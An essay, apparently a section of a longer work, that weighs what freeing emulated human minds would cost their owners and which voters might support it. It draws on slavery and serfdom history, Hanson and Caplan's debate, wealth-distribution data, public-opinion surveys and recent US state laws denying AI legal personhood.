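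When Norway's fund excludes a company, it sells its shares to another investor, much as a slaveholder with scruples might have sold his slaves instead of freeing them. The sale frees nobody who works for the company. It can still change the politics, because the seller no longer has money at stake, as happened in north-eastern Brazil after owners there sold slaves to the coffee provinces. Now that their fund has sold its tobacco shares, Norwegians can likewise support stricter rules on tobacco companies without reducing its value.

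Norway reconsidered the fund's rules when following them risked becoming expensive. In 2025 the fund faced growing pressure to sell companies whose products Israel was using in Gaza and the West Bank. Jens Stoltenberg, the finance minister, warned that the rules could force it to sell some of the world's largest technology companies, which were among its biggest holdings. That November, parliament suspended new ethical exclusions while it had the rules reviewed.

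## Who would own emulated workers, and what would their freedom cost the owners?

Unlike any worker people have owned before, an emulation can be copied with all its skills and memories, which matters a great deal for its price. The economist Robin Hanson has studied what copying would do to wages and property since the 1990s. *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson 1994) starts with an emulated contract lawyer who is deciding whether to let someone copy her. She might well agree if the copy could earn enough to find life worth living. If lawyers' pay is far above that level, the copy could even start out owing money for its own hardware and still be glad to exist. So she keeps agreeing, and pay keeps falling, until it reaches the lowest amount that she or any similar lawyer would accept. Even if only a few emulations think like this, a large fraction of all contract lawyers could end up as copies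 of one woman.

*The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) applies the same reasoning to a whole economy. Emulations ("ems") take over most jobs, and the economy doubles in size every few weeks. Once emulations of about a thousand people compete for work, almost all wages fall to within roughly a factor of four of what it costs to rent an emulation's hardware and supply it with power and cooling. In io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, Hanson said the wage covers the hardware, a share of the training cost (spread over every copy of the trained worker), and whatever extra it takes to get two good emulations to compete for the job.

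Biological humans could not live on such wages. Hanson expects most would not have to, because humans would have owned everything the new economy grew out of. His colleague Bryan Caplan, on the economics site Econlib, quotes a passage from the book in which humans keep their real estate, shares, bonds and patents and become "the retirees of this new world". Anyone without such assets might have to rely on charity. In 1994 Hanson advised people to prepare by swapping some of their future wages for shares in mutual funds.

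Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, makes a similar forecast about AI in general and guesses there is a one in three chance that human wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years. He adds that people could still live well on dividends and government payments.

Hanson's book also assumes that other kinds of AI will be less than halfway to human ability when emulations arrive. That now looks much less plausible than when he wrote it. If emulations ever come, they will probably compete with software that already does much of the same work, which would reduce what their owners earn from them.

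### Would emulations be slaves?

Hanson sees no good reason to expect most emulations to be slaves, though he doesn't claim that all would be free. Caplan thinks a large majority would in effect be slaves. He doubts they would be conscious, so the prospect doesn't trouble him. In July 2016 Caplan set out his reasoning as five premises.

**Most people would not see emulations as human, and neither would the law.** Caplan later wrote on Econlib that he expected people to treat them worse than animals and more like characters in a video game. Hanson replies in *Caplan Debate Status*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, that the first scans would destroy the brain, so the first people scanned must either expect good treatment or die against their will. This offers little protection, because a dying person might accept poor odds, and Hanson himself suggested in 1994 that many early emulations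 might come from people frozen after death. Expecting good treatment would also do little to protect them unless a court enforced it. Hanson concedes in another post, *The Future of Slavery*, that attitudes to slavery could later change.

**Humans would choose which brains to copy and where the copies wake up.** Caplan says slavery would be one of their options unless law or conscience stopped them. Hanson mostly concedes this. If the law allowed slavery, a single productive slave could be copied to fill every slave job in the economy, and the extent of slavery would depend on whether it was profitable.

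**Not knowing how much workers can do is a self-interested owner's only reason not to treat them as slaves.** Hanson disagrees, and describes a range of arrangements owners have used. An owner can control everything and threaten pain, as on a plantation. He can leave the worker some discretion and some of the income, as masters often did with skilled slaves. He can convert ownership into a debt and let the worker choose a job to pay it off, or sell the worker's freedom outright. Hanson thinks that full control suits simple physical work, but that most emulations would do complex work, and that for them "debt should be good enough".

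Caplan replied in Econlib (2016) that the research on motivating workers is about people who can quit. He pointed to Stalin's nuclear scientists, who couldn't quit and built a bomb quickly in fear of their lives. One weapons programme is weak evidence, but he is right that studies of ordinary employees can't settle what motivates people who aren't free to leave. Hanson was also wrong to put slaves at about 10% of the population of the American South. Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, pointed out that they were at least a quarter in Tennessee and 57% in South Carolina. Hansen added that the South had well-developed credit markets for buying slaves, so a general lack of credit can hardly explain why owners rarely turned slavery into debt. However, lenders who gave credit to planters might not have given it to slaves.

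**Copying would let owners find out how much a worker can do, which slaveholders often didn't know.** A master who set a quota too high punished people who were doing their best. In Caplan's scenario, an owner would run a few dozen copies of a worker, threaten them with death, see what they managed, and hold every later copy to that standard. In the comments, Peter McCluskey objected that this works only if the tasks stay much the same. An emulation running a thousand times faster than a human experiences nearly three years in one day, so an owner who checked once a day would be about as well informed as the owner of a ship on a long voyage. Owners could use other emulations as overseers, much as planters used slave drivers, but McCluskey expects those overseers to sympathise with the workers.

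**Human control would not loosen as the economy grew, because owners would have selected docile workers.** In *My Caplan Turing Test* on Overcoming Bias, Hanson replies that selecting so strongly for docility would be worthwhile only if rebellions were frequent and costly. Either the rebellions or the extreme docility would then make slaves worse workers than free emulations. Caplan finds such selection unsurprising, since a docile slave saves the owner the expense of frightening him. Hanson makes a better point in the 1994 paper, warning that treating emulations as property might be especially unwise because sharply segregated classes, including slaves, have rebelled before.

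Much of the answer depends on how people would feel about emulations, which nobody can know yet. The most important question for owners is how much more they would earn from slaves than from free workers. Caplan thinks they would earn much more, because a worker who can credibly threaten to quit gets a much larger share of what he produces. Hanson thinks the difference would be small. In an earlier Econlib post, Caplan reports that he and Hanson both expect humans to live well above subsistence while the machines earn only their upkeep.

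### Who would the owners be?

Caplan and Hanson also disagree about how much humans would own. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson expects the human share of income to fall slowly as emulations accumulate property. In Caplan's scenario, emulations own nothing, so humans would keep all the income. Neither says much about which humans would receive it.

Most American adults already own some shares, counting those held in mutual funds and retirement accounts. Gallup found that 58% did in April 2026, according to The Motley Fool, down from 62% in Gallup's *What Percentage of Americans Own Stock?* (2025). The Motley Fool also reports that 61% of adults have a retirement savings account and 37% own shares, bonds or funds outside one.

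Far fewer people pick their own shares. The latest official figures come from the Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Family Finances from 2022 to 2025* (2026). In 2025, 19% of families owned shares directly, and their typical holding was $30,000 (Beren, 2026, *Fewer Families Own Stocks Directly, 19.0% in 2025*). In 2022, 21% of families owned shares directly, and the median holding in the bottom half, counting retirement accounts and funds, was only $12,600 (Beren, 2026, *58% of Americans Own Stocks*).

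Stock wealth is much more concentrated than stock ownership. The richest 1% of Americans own more stock than the bottom 90% combined. The richest tenth own over 87% of company stock and mutual funds, according to an April 2026 Yahoo Finance article reposted by a forum user, marcus, in *Richest 1% Has More Than The 90% At The Bottom, In USA*. Stocks also make up a larger share of American household wealth than ever before. Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026) puts that share at 33% at the end of 2025 and attributes it to the rise in AI companies.

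If American companies bought emulations tomorrow, a majority of voters would own a piece of them, but most of those voters would own very little. Owners would be the majority under the number version of the claim, while under the stake version it would matter that a few million families had a lot to lose and a great many had almost nothing to lose.

A public fund would spread ownership stakes more evenly. In October 2025 the AI company Anthropic included national wealth funds with stakes in AI among its ideas for coping with rapid economic change. In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a share in the growth from AI, including people who own no investments. Congress enacted a smaller version of the idea in 2025, when it voted to put $1,000 into an account for each American child born from 2025 to 2028, invested in funds that track American shares.

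People who own shares directly can sell them if the source of the money bothers them, but citizens could not sell their equal claims on a national fund.

### Owning the worker or owning the machine

A planter who freed his slaves could still own the fields, and the freed slaves still needed food and shelter. Similarly, whoever owns the computer, power and cooling that an emulation needs can charge for them whether or not the emulation is free.

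It therefore matters what a fund's "AI companies" would own. They might own the emulations themselves, meaning the right to run them, copy them and keep what they produce, or they might own the chips and power stations and collect rent. Emancipation would end the income from owning emulations but leave the rent largely intact. In August 2025 the American government took a stake of about 10% in the chip maker Intel, and if emulations ran on Intel's chips, taxpayers would profit whether or not the emulations were free. The nobles of Russia's Baltic provinces were in a similar position when they freed their serfs but kept all the land.

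In Hanson's 1994 scenario, humans don't need to own emulations. They hold shares in firms that lend emulations the money for their hardware. To discourage default, lenders could refuse to lend to any emulation if another copy of the same person had deliberately failed to repay. The borrowers would be legally free, but a copy that starts life in debt and must keep working to pay for its computer might notice little difference from being owned, and the lender would notice even less.

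Churches, colleges, state governments and businesses also owned slaves, according to a study that Chiswick and Robinson cite. So a few people in the South did have a financial interest in slaves they would not have known by name.

### What would one emancipation cost?

Call the value of the worker's output Y, the cost of upkeep U, and whatever the former owner can still earn from the worker after emancipation F, all per year. Then:

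yearly loss = (Y − U) − F

If r is the yearly return that the owner could get elsewhere, the loss over T years is worth this much today:

total loss = (Y − U − F) × [1 − (1 + r)^−T] / r

If the worker would have lasted indefinitely, as an emulation might, this comes to (Y − U − F)/r. Slave prices in the South roughly followed (Y − U)/r. Chiswick and Robinson cite an estimated return of about 10% a year, so a slave who sold for $1,000 earned the owner about $100 a year more than upkeep. The owner would have lost less than the slave's price from emancipation if he could have hired the same person afterwards at a profit.

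Here is an example with invented numbers. A company owns an emulation whose work is worth $16,000 a year and whose hardware and power cost $10,000, so the company makes $6,000 a year. The law then frees the emulation. The company hires it back for $15,000 a year, and the emulation pays for its own hardware and power out of that. The company now makes $1,000 a year, which is $5,000 less than before. At a 5% return, that yearly loss is equivalent to losing about $62,000 today if it lasts 20 years, or $100,000 if it lasts forever.

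The $5,000 is the free wage minus the upkeep. If the company can hire the worker back at a wage w and the work is just as good, F is Y − w, and the yearly loss is w − U, however much the worker produces. The owners' loss therefore depends on how far free workers' pay would rise above the cost of running them.

### Is a worker on subsistence wages worth owning?

Hanson thinks low wages would protect emulations from slavery. In Overcoming Bias' *Min Em Wage Enslaves?*, he quotes the economist Paul Krugman on serfdom. By 1300, when western Europe was crowded and wages were low, lords had little reason to keep peasants as serfs, since a free man cost hardly more than a serf. In Russia, from the 16th century, newly opened land made labour scarce, and the ruling class stopped peasants from leaving for better terms. Hanson concludes that a high minimum wage for emulations could backfire. If an emulation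 costs $10 a year to run and the market wage is $100, many people will be tempted to run stolen copies as slaves on hidden computers.

Barnett's model of wages can be used to show why the profit might vanish. It makes output depend on labour L, capital K and land W:

Y = A × L^a × K^b × W^c, with a + b + c = 1

Here Y is the economy's total output, A is technology, and one more worker adds aY/L. If anyone can add workers by copying them, owners will keep copying until the next worker adds only its upkeep, U, so that aY/L = U. At that point the workers' whole contribution, aY, equals their whole upkeep, UL, and owning them yields nothing. The rest of the output goes to whoever owns the capital and the land, and they would collect it even if the workers were free.

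The argument is sound but incomplete, because "near subsistence" covers a wide range. McCluskey's review of the book (*The Age of Em*, Bayesian Investor, 2016) asks whether Hanson means wages 50% above subsistence or 1%. The difference matters a great deal to an owner. The table uses the same invented upkeep of $10,000 a year.

| Free wage | Owner's loss each year | Value of the loss for ever, at 5% |
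|---|---|---|
| $10,100 (1% above upkeep) | $100 | $2,000 |
| $15,000 (50% above) | $5,000 | $100,000 |
| $40,000 (four times upkeep) | $30,000 | $600,000 |
| $100,000 (ten times upkeep) | $90,000 | $1.8 million |

Hanson estimates that wages would be within about a factor of four of the hardware cost, a range that covers the first three rows of the table. At the top of that range, an owner could take three-quarters of what a free worker would be paid. Some of that money would cover training, which an owner also has to pay for, so the table slightly overstates the owner's loss. Even so, Hanson's claim that low wages remove most of the profit from slavery is convincing only at the bottom of the range.

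The loss to each shareholder also depends on the number of workers. If there were 100 emulations for each human shareholder, a loss of $100 a year on each emulation would come to $10,000 a year per shareholder. But those 100 emulations would cost $1 million a year to run, and a shareholder living off an economy of that size would probably be rich enough not to care about the loss.

Slavery might not be profitable at very thin margins. A reader of *The Future of Slavery* noted that if emulations earned only 0.1% above subsistence, spending 0.1% on watching them would use up the whole profit. Customers who paid slightly more for work by free emulations would have the same effect. But emancipation doesn't automatically follow when owners have little to lose. New Jersey never passed a law to free its last slaves, even though they sold for as little as $20.

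### Which freedoms would be expensive?

A law that only let emulations quit and look for another employer would cost owners very little if every employer paid about the same low wage. The right to refuse copying might not raise wages much, even though it sounds more threatening to owners. By Hanson's reasoning, a few capable emulations who agreed to be copied would be enough to fill a whole profession.

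Owners would lose more if the emulations who were best at a job all refused together. Hanson suggested in 1994 that copies of the same person might centralise decisions about copying to keep their wages up. He now expects most wages to go to copies of about a thousand people, few enough that some sort of cartel is conceivable. If bargaining or a minimum wage raised pay from $10,100 to $15,000, owners would lose fifty times as much.

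A right to go on existing might also be expensive. Hanson expects most emulated work to be done by copies that start in the morning and end when the task is finished. A copy that works for eight hours and then ends needs a third of the hardware of one that also rests for sixteen, so a law against ending copies could triple the hardware cost of such work. But running an emulation at a thousandth of human speed costs about a thousandth as much, so employers might avoid most of this expense by retiring workers to a life of leisure at that speed, for a few dollars a year.

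Freedom could also make the workers more productive, which would raise F. Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing* argues for giving AI workers property and contract rights partly for this reason, and suggests that the companies that made them could keep a share of their earnings. Suppose the invented company's emulation produced $21,000 a year once free, instead of $16,000, and the company took a third of that. The company would get $7,000, up from $6,000, and the worker would have $4,000 left after upkeep.

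The Windfall Trust article supports the idea with Markevich and Zhuravskaya's estimate that ending serfdom raised Russia's output by nearly 18%. But most of such a gain may go to people other than the owners. The article accepts that forced labour has often been very profitable for those who controlled it, which is why owners have rarely tried to make more money by freeing their workers.

### How do these stakes compare with the slaveholders'?

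The South's slaves were worth $3.1 to $3.6 billion just before the Civil War, an average of $8,100 to $9,400 for each of about 385,000 owners. If all eight million white people in the slave states had owned equal shares in the slaves, each would have had $390 to $450 at stake.

The British grant of £20 million averaged at most £800 for each of the 25,000 or more owners. It cost the public about 17 shillings for each of the United Kingdom's 24 million people, or what a farm labourer might earn in a week and a half.

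Suppose that freeing emulations would take $1 trillion off the value of American companies (another invented number), and that Americans own all the shares.

| Who bears the loss | Total | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Southern slaveholders, 1860 | $3.1–3.6 billion | $8,100–9,400 per owner |
| All white people in the slave states, if they had shared equally | $3.1–3.6 billion | $390–450 per person |
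| Richest tenth of American households today | $870 billion | about $65,000 per household |
| The other nine-tenths | $130 billion | about $1,100 per household |
| All Americans, through an equal public fund | $1 trillion | about $2,900 per person |

The bottom 90% of households together have a little over $55 trillion in wealth, going by Bloomberg Government's *Rich Americans Had a Good 2025, While Everyone Else Fell Behind* (2026). That is about $460,000 each on average, so a loss of $1,100 would be roughly a quarter of 1% of the average household's wealth. Many of these households own no shares and would lose nothing. Under an equal public fund, most people would have more to lose from freeing the emulations, since the fund would give them a larger share of the emulations than they have of the stock market now.

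A fund like that would also make compensation nearly pointless. British taxpayers could reduce slave-owners' losses because the two groups were mostly different people. If every citizen owned an equal share of the emulations, the government would have to tax the same people it was compensating. If shares were distributed as they are today, most of the compensation would go to the richest tenth.

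## If most people owned a share, which humans would still want emulations freed?

A pessimist could argue that nobody would want emulations freed. Most voters would draw income from emulated labour, and freeing the emulations would lower that income. No outsiders could overrule these voters the way Parliament in London overruled Jamaica's planters. On this argument, emulations would stay bound as long as they earned a profit.

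The first premise, that most voters would draw income from emulations, would be true under an equal public fund. It would be barely true if shares stayed as unevenly spread as they are in the United States now. In the bottom half of American families, the median shareholding was $12,600 in 2022. If a fifth of that were in companies that owned emulations and earned 5% a year, a family with the median holding would get $126 a year from those companies.

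Whether freeing emulations would lower shareholders' income depends on how far the emulations' pay would rise above their upkeep, and the rise could be tiny. But people vote based on what they expect to happen, and owners have good reason to make pessimistic forecasts, as Virginia's eastern delegates did in 1832.

The argument also assumes that people vote to protect their income. Experiments on share ownership suggest that even a small holding sways only a few voters in every hundred. Delaware's legislators turned down a plan that would have cost most of their voters almost nothing, and Chile's senators freed slaves without paying the owners, neither of which we would predict from financial interests alone.

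The premise about outsiders holds up best. If most people in a country owned a share in its emulations, no imperial government abroad could impose abolition, and the people without a share would be too few to outvote the owners on their own. Judges are a partial exception, since court rulings ended slavery in Massachusetts in the 1780s without an abolition law. But a legislature can often change the law that judges apply.

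So most people are unlikely to want emulations freed out of self-interest, but that doesn't mean nobody would want it. Only about a fifth of British men over 15 had signed an antislavery petition by 1833, yet Parliament voted for abolition because most other people did not care enough to resist. A minority might be enough again if the other owners each had little to lose.

### People with few or no shares

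About 42% of American adults own no shares. They would be the largest group with no investment income to lose, and they might resent an economy that paid other people for work they used to do.

Most southern families without slaves never pressed for abolition, although many in western Virginia did. People who own no share in emulations may be indifferent to freeing them, and many would benefit from the cheap services emulations provide.

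The main doubt is that these voters would probably ask for a share of the profits before they asked anyone to give the profits up. A government could tax companies and put the money into a public fund, which would make everyone a part-owner of emulations much more easily than Spratt could have made every white southerner a slaveholder. Each voter with a share would then have a reason to oppose freeing the emulations. The only people without a stake would be those the fund excluded, such as recent immigrants, who often can't vote.

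### Workers whom emulations undercut

About three in five American adults have a job, so human workers could be a majority of voters when emulations arrive. They would have a much stronger motive to want emulations freed than people who merely lacked shares, because workers could lose most of their income.

But freeing the emulations would not give human workers their jobs back, because free emulations could still accept wages too low for a human to live on. Those workers would gain more from a ban on emulations, or from a minimum wage so high that nobody would hire an emulation.

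Voters in Oregon made a similar choice in 1857, when they voted on a constitution. They rejected slavery by 7,727 votes to 2,645, and on the same day voted 8,640 to 1,081 to keep free black people out. Many white settlers opposed slavery because they didn't want to compete with slaves, and they also didn't want free black people as neighbours.

Some labour unions have already taken a similar position on AI. According to Digital Minds Newsletter's *The Vatican, AI Legal Personhood, and Claude’s Constitution*, unions joined faith groups and AI researchers in backing a declaration that demanded "No AI Personhood". The declaration concerns AI in general, and its supporters might feel differently about a copy of a human being. Still, the unions' support is some evidence that organised workers would not lead a campaign for emulations' rights.

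A ban on further copying might even make existing emulations harder to free. If it left them in bondage, their labour would become scarcer and more valuable, and their owners would have more to lose by freeing them. The American ban on slave imports in 1808 likewise left the slaves already in the country in bondage.

### The people who were scanned, and their families

An emulation would remember a human life, including the people in it. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) argues that emulation could count as survival for the person scanned, much like waking from a coma. A widow who agreed would think a company owned her husband, so she might want him freed.

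This group would start out very small. If copies of about a thousand people did most of the work, as Hanson expects, and each had 20 close relatives, there would be only about 20,000 relatives. But they might be unusually influential. Hanson writes on Overcoming Bias that the first scans would be of high earners at the peak of their careers, and that scans of the most promising young children would soon follow. These scans would destroy the brain, so the parents would presumably demand strong promises about how the emulated child would live.

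From the sixteenth century to the early nineteenth, North African raiders enslaved Europeans and, later, Americans. The captives' families petitioned governments and raised ransoms to get them back, but few campaigned against slavery in general.

Families of emulations might behave the same way. They could pay for one copy to live in comfort while thousands of others kept working. They might also earn royalties from the copies, and so have more to lose than almost anyone else if the copies were freed. Kinship is not a reliable protection, since some slaveholders in the American South kept their own children as slaves.

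The group would be much larger if scanning became a common way to avoid death. Anyone who planned to become an emulation would want the law to protect emulations, just as De Bow hoped that poor white men would defend slavery because they might own a slave one day. If a tenth of voters had such plans, they would outnumber the relatives many times over. However, they could protect themselves with a narrower law that freed emulations who had paid for their own hardware and left the workers bound. Free black people lived beside slaves in every southern state, so a society can keep up such a distinction for a long time.

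### Shareholders who object on principle

Some owners would want emulations freed because they thought owning them was wrong, as Pennsylvania's Quakers thought owning slaves was. In Britain in the 1790s, hundreds of thousands of people stopped buying slave-grown sugar. Objecting on principle should cost a small shareholder much less than it cost a slaveholder.

People may also be reluctant to mistreat machines even when they see no victim. PRISM's *A Future with Digital Minds?*, an interview with the psychologist Lucius Caviola, mentions experiments in which people refused to harm an AI in an economic game although they believed it was not conscious. But players in such a game know which choice is harmful, while someone who owns a share through a pension might never face such a choice.

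An investor who objected and sold her shares, as Norway's fund does, would free no emulations and would lose any vote she had at company meetings. She would help the emulations more by keeping her shares and voting, or by asking for a law.

The number of objectors would depend on how many people thought emulations could suffer. Caplan expects normal humans to feel little sympathy for them.

### Countries that own little emulated labour

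Companies in a few rich countries might own most emulations. Most people would live elsewhere and would lose little or nothing if emulations were freed. Their governments could refuse to buy work done by bound emulations, or declare free any emulation that ran on a computer in their territory. Some would do so out of sympathy, and others because free emulations would bring skills and pay taxes.

Canada and Mexico gave refuge to slaves who escaped from the United States, and British warships forced Brazil to stop importing slaves. Britain could do this because it had the strongest navy in the world, but a country with few emulations would probably be poor and weak in an economy that ran on them. It might also depend on cheap services from the countries it was criticising.

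Escape would also work differently for emulations. When a slave fled a plantation, the planter lost a worker. If an emulation sent a copy of itself abroad, the copy would be free, but the original would still be working for its owner, so the number of emulations held would not fall.

Even so, the free copy could help the others. It would remember their work and could describe it in public. Frederick Douglass, who escaped from slavery in Maryland in 1838, became one of the best-known abolitionists in America and Britain partly because he could speak from experience. The copy could also sell the same skills in competition with its former owner, which would reduce the owner's profit from the copies left behind.

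### What if emulations could vote?

Emulations have the clearest interest in their own freedom, but they could vote for it only if humans first gave them the vote. In the United States, Congress made the former Confederate states let black men vote in 1867, two years after the Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery, partly because Republicans expected to gain from their votes. A party losing among human voters might have the same motive for giving emulations the vote.

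Because emulations can be copied, giving them the vote would be far riskier than any past extension of the franchise. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) imagine that humans could make exact duplicates of themselves. Without new rules, elections would go to whoever was willing and able to pay for the most "voting-clones". In a later paper, they conclude that a democracy must either modify the rule of one person, one vote or regulate the creation of digital minds once it becomes possible to mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause.

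If emulations could vote, an election could become cheap to win. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 million humans vote and only 30% of them want emulations freed. That side would need just over 40 million extra votes to win. An emulation that costs $10,000 a year to run costs about $27 for election day, so 40 million of them would cost about $1.1 billion. That is less than a tenth of the roughly $16 billion that candidates and outside groups spent on the American federal elections of 2024.

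If emulations could vote, owners could buy votes the same way, by choosing to copy those who wanted things to stay as they were. The three-fifths rule gave slaveholders more political power by counting three-fifths of the enslaved population toward seats in Congress. Giving emulations the vote while they were still owned could therefore make their freedom less likely.

Shulman and Bostrom suggest that people who copied themselves might have to share their vote with the copies. If someone had k copies, she and each copy would cast 1/(k + 1) of a vote, so making more copies would gain her no extra voting power. But if copies of a thousand people did all the work, millions or billions of emulations would have about a thousand votes between them, and could win only with human support. An original who was still alive would also be left with almost no vote of her own, which would give her a reason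 to oppose the idea.

Another possibility is a minimum voting age. If an emulation could vote only after 18 years of experience since it was copied, then at $10,000 a year each new vote would cost $180,000. Running the emulation faster would not make this much cheaper, because it would take more hardware. But the rule would deny the vote to a new copy who remembered 40 years of adult life, and most emulations would never qualify if they lasted only a day.

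Governments could also license copying. A commenter in the forum discussion *Ideas wanted democracy in an em world* thinks this would end badly. Either most emulations would be unlicensed copies without a vote, or every copy would have full rights, so the government would brutally repress an illegal underworld of copies. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that the law might limit the political power of illegally mass-produced copies, even if they had the same moral status as everyone else, so that nobody had a reason to make them.

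Humans could also oppose freeing emulations because they feared that emulations would then get the vote. Shulman and Bostrom point out that if digital minds were an enormous majority, ordinary democratic principles would entitle them to control taxes and the property system. A human who expected freedom to lead to voting rights would therefore see freeing emulations as a risk to everything he owned, as well as to his profit from bound labour. White voters in Delaware seem to have had a similar fear in 1862, although freeing the state's slaves would not have given them the vote.

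Legislatures could let emulations quit their jobs, own property and refuse to be copied without letting them vote. Most of the people Britain freed in the 1830s could not vote either. Shulman and Bostrom think that humans and digital minds could both do very well. If digital minds made the world vastly richer, humans might get most of what they wanted from 0.01% of its resources. But it would be hard to make a promise that would still hold once humans were badly outnumbered.

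### What do people think of digital minds now?

Nobody seems to have surveyed the public on whether the law should free emulations that the public owns. The closest surveys are about sentient AI (AI that can feel) or the moral importance of digital copies of humans.

Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*, surveyed American adults in 2021 and 2023. In 2023, 38% supported legal rights for sentient AI and 69% supported banning its development, so some people must have supported both. They could consistently think that a being should not exist but would deserve protection if it did. But a ban was far more popular than rights, which is bad for emulations if the workers they undercut are choosing between the two.

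The question about rights also told people to assume that the AI was sentient, which many of them doubt. *Public Skepticism about AI Consciousness* reports five experiments in which a total of 3,455 people imagined AI systems that looked and behaved just like humans. On average, they rated these systems about as conscious as an ant. Ratings rose when the researchers described the system as an exact digital copy of a human brain, and rose most when a human gradually became the AI while keeping memories and other mental traits.

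That result matters for emulations because their best claim to sympathy is that they remember being human. However, the change in the experiment is gradual, and Hanson expects emulations to begin differently. Scanning a brain destructively and then starting a thousand copies gives an observer much less sense that one person has continued.

Another online survey asked 400 Americans about something closer to an emulation. It described "digital humans" whose bodies and brains worked exactly like biological ones, and stated that they would have the same capacity for suffering. Participants rated how bad it would be to harm one, on a scale from 0 (not at all bad) to 100 (as bad as harming a typical human). The average was 44, compared with 84 for a chimpanzee. Participants rated digital humans as more intelligent than chimpanzees but much less able to suffer, so many evidently did not accept the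 statement about suffering.

The answers varied widely and were easy to change. The average rose from 44 to 57 after a short conversation in which the language model GPT-4o argued that harming a digital human was as bad as harming a biological one. Some participants may only have said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. The survey also recruited people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and Digital Minds Newsletter cites a report that such samples may show much less moral concern for AI than the American public feels.

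University of Waterloo's *AI conscious most people say yes* describes a less sceptical survey, in which most people attributed some degree of consciousness to systems like ChatGPT. This is partly compatible with the sceptical findings, since someone who thinks a chatbot is slightly conscious might still rank it with an ant. Even if many people believed software was slightly conscious, that would not amount to a movement to free it.

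Views could change once emulations existed and could speak for themselves. Caviola and the philosopher Bradford Saad asked experts to forecast public opinion ten years after the first digital minds appear. The experts expected about half of citizens to support basic protection from harm, and about a third to support civil rights beyond that. A third of voters is more than the British abolitionists ever persuaded to sign a petition, though these forecasts are about a hypothetical public.

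### What have American states decided?

Several American legislatures have already voted that AI can't be a legal person, an entity that can hold legal rights and duties. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) counts at least nine states that have introduced or passed such measures.

| State | Status of the measure |
|---|---|
| Idaho | law since 2022 |
| North Dakota | law since 2023 |
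| Utah | law since 2024 |
| Tennessee | law since April 2026; passed 93–2 in the House and 26–6 in the Senate |
| Oklahoma | passed the House 94–2 in March 2026, then stalled in the Senate |
| Ohio, Missouri, South Carolina, Washington | bills pending in June 2026 |
| Kentucky | proposed in September 2026 |

The sponsors were mostly worried about present-day AI. Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) mentions companies that had named robots chief executive and candidates who had tried to run chatbots for office. Cody Maynard, who sponsored Oklahoma's bill, worried about people trying to marry AI companions. In Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*, he argues that a man-made tool should not have "any more rights than a hammer would".

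HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) reports that Maynard hopes to bring some of these ideas back. The idea also has Democratic support. *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) reports that the Kentucky proposal comes from a Democrat, Adrielle Camuel, who also wants to stop people from using AI to avoid criminal liability. AI was almost an afterthought in Washington State's bill, which followed a local vote to give a river legal rights and lists AI alongside atmospheric gases and weather.

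Probably few of these legislators were thinking about copies of human brains, but the wording of some measures would cover them. According to FastDemocracy, Tennessee's law excludes "a software program" and any type of machine from the definition of a person, and an emulation is a software program.

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would declare all AI "nonsentient" under state law, defining AI as any software, machine or system that can simulate humanlike cognitive functions such as learning. AI could not marry or own property, and whatever it earned would belong to the person or company responsible for it. An emulated lawyer in Ohio might remember her wedding and buying her house, but she would legally be neither married nor a homeowner, and her fees would go to the company that ran her.

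Some of the arguments for these laws would not apply to emulations. Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, oppose AI personhood partly because the architecture of current artificial neural networks makes consciousness unlikely. That argument would be much weaker against a faithful emulation, which would copy the organisation of a human brain. They also argue that even a conscious AI would have the wrong kind of consciousness for personhood, and that the "swarm-like" nature of today's leading systems makes this problem worse. That objection might still apply to a thousand copies of one lawyer, though each copy would have the lawyer's sense of being a single person.

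The Regulatory Review criticises the laws for having no expiry date and no procedure for reconsidering them if the science changes. Legislatures could still repeal them by ordinary vote, and the Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal-rights group, has challenged Utah's law in court. But the laws would put supporters of freedom at a disadvantage, because supporters would have to pass a new law and owners would only have to block it.

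The margins in Tennessee and Oklahoma also show that legislators don't need a financial stake to deny rights to a class of possible persons, since hardly anyone in either state was earning money from a conscious machine. If emulations arrived and most voters owned a share, those voters would have a financial reason to oppose repealing these laws.
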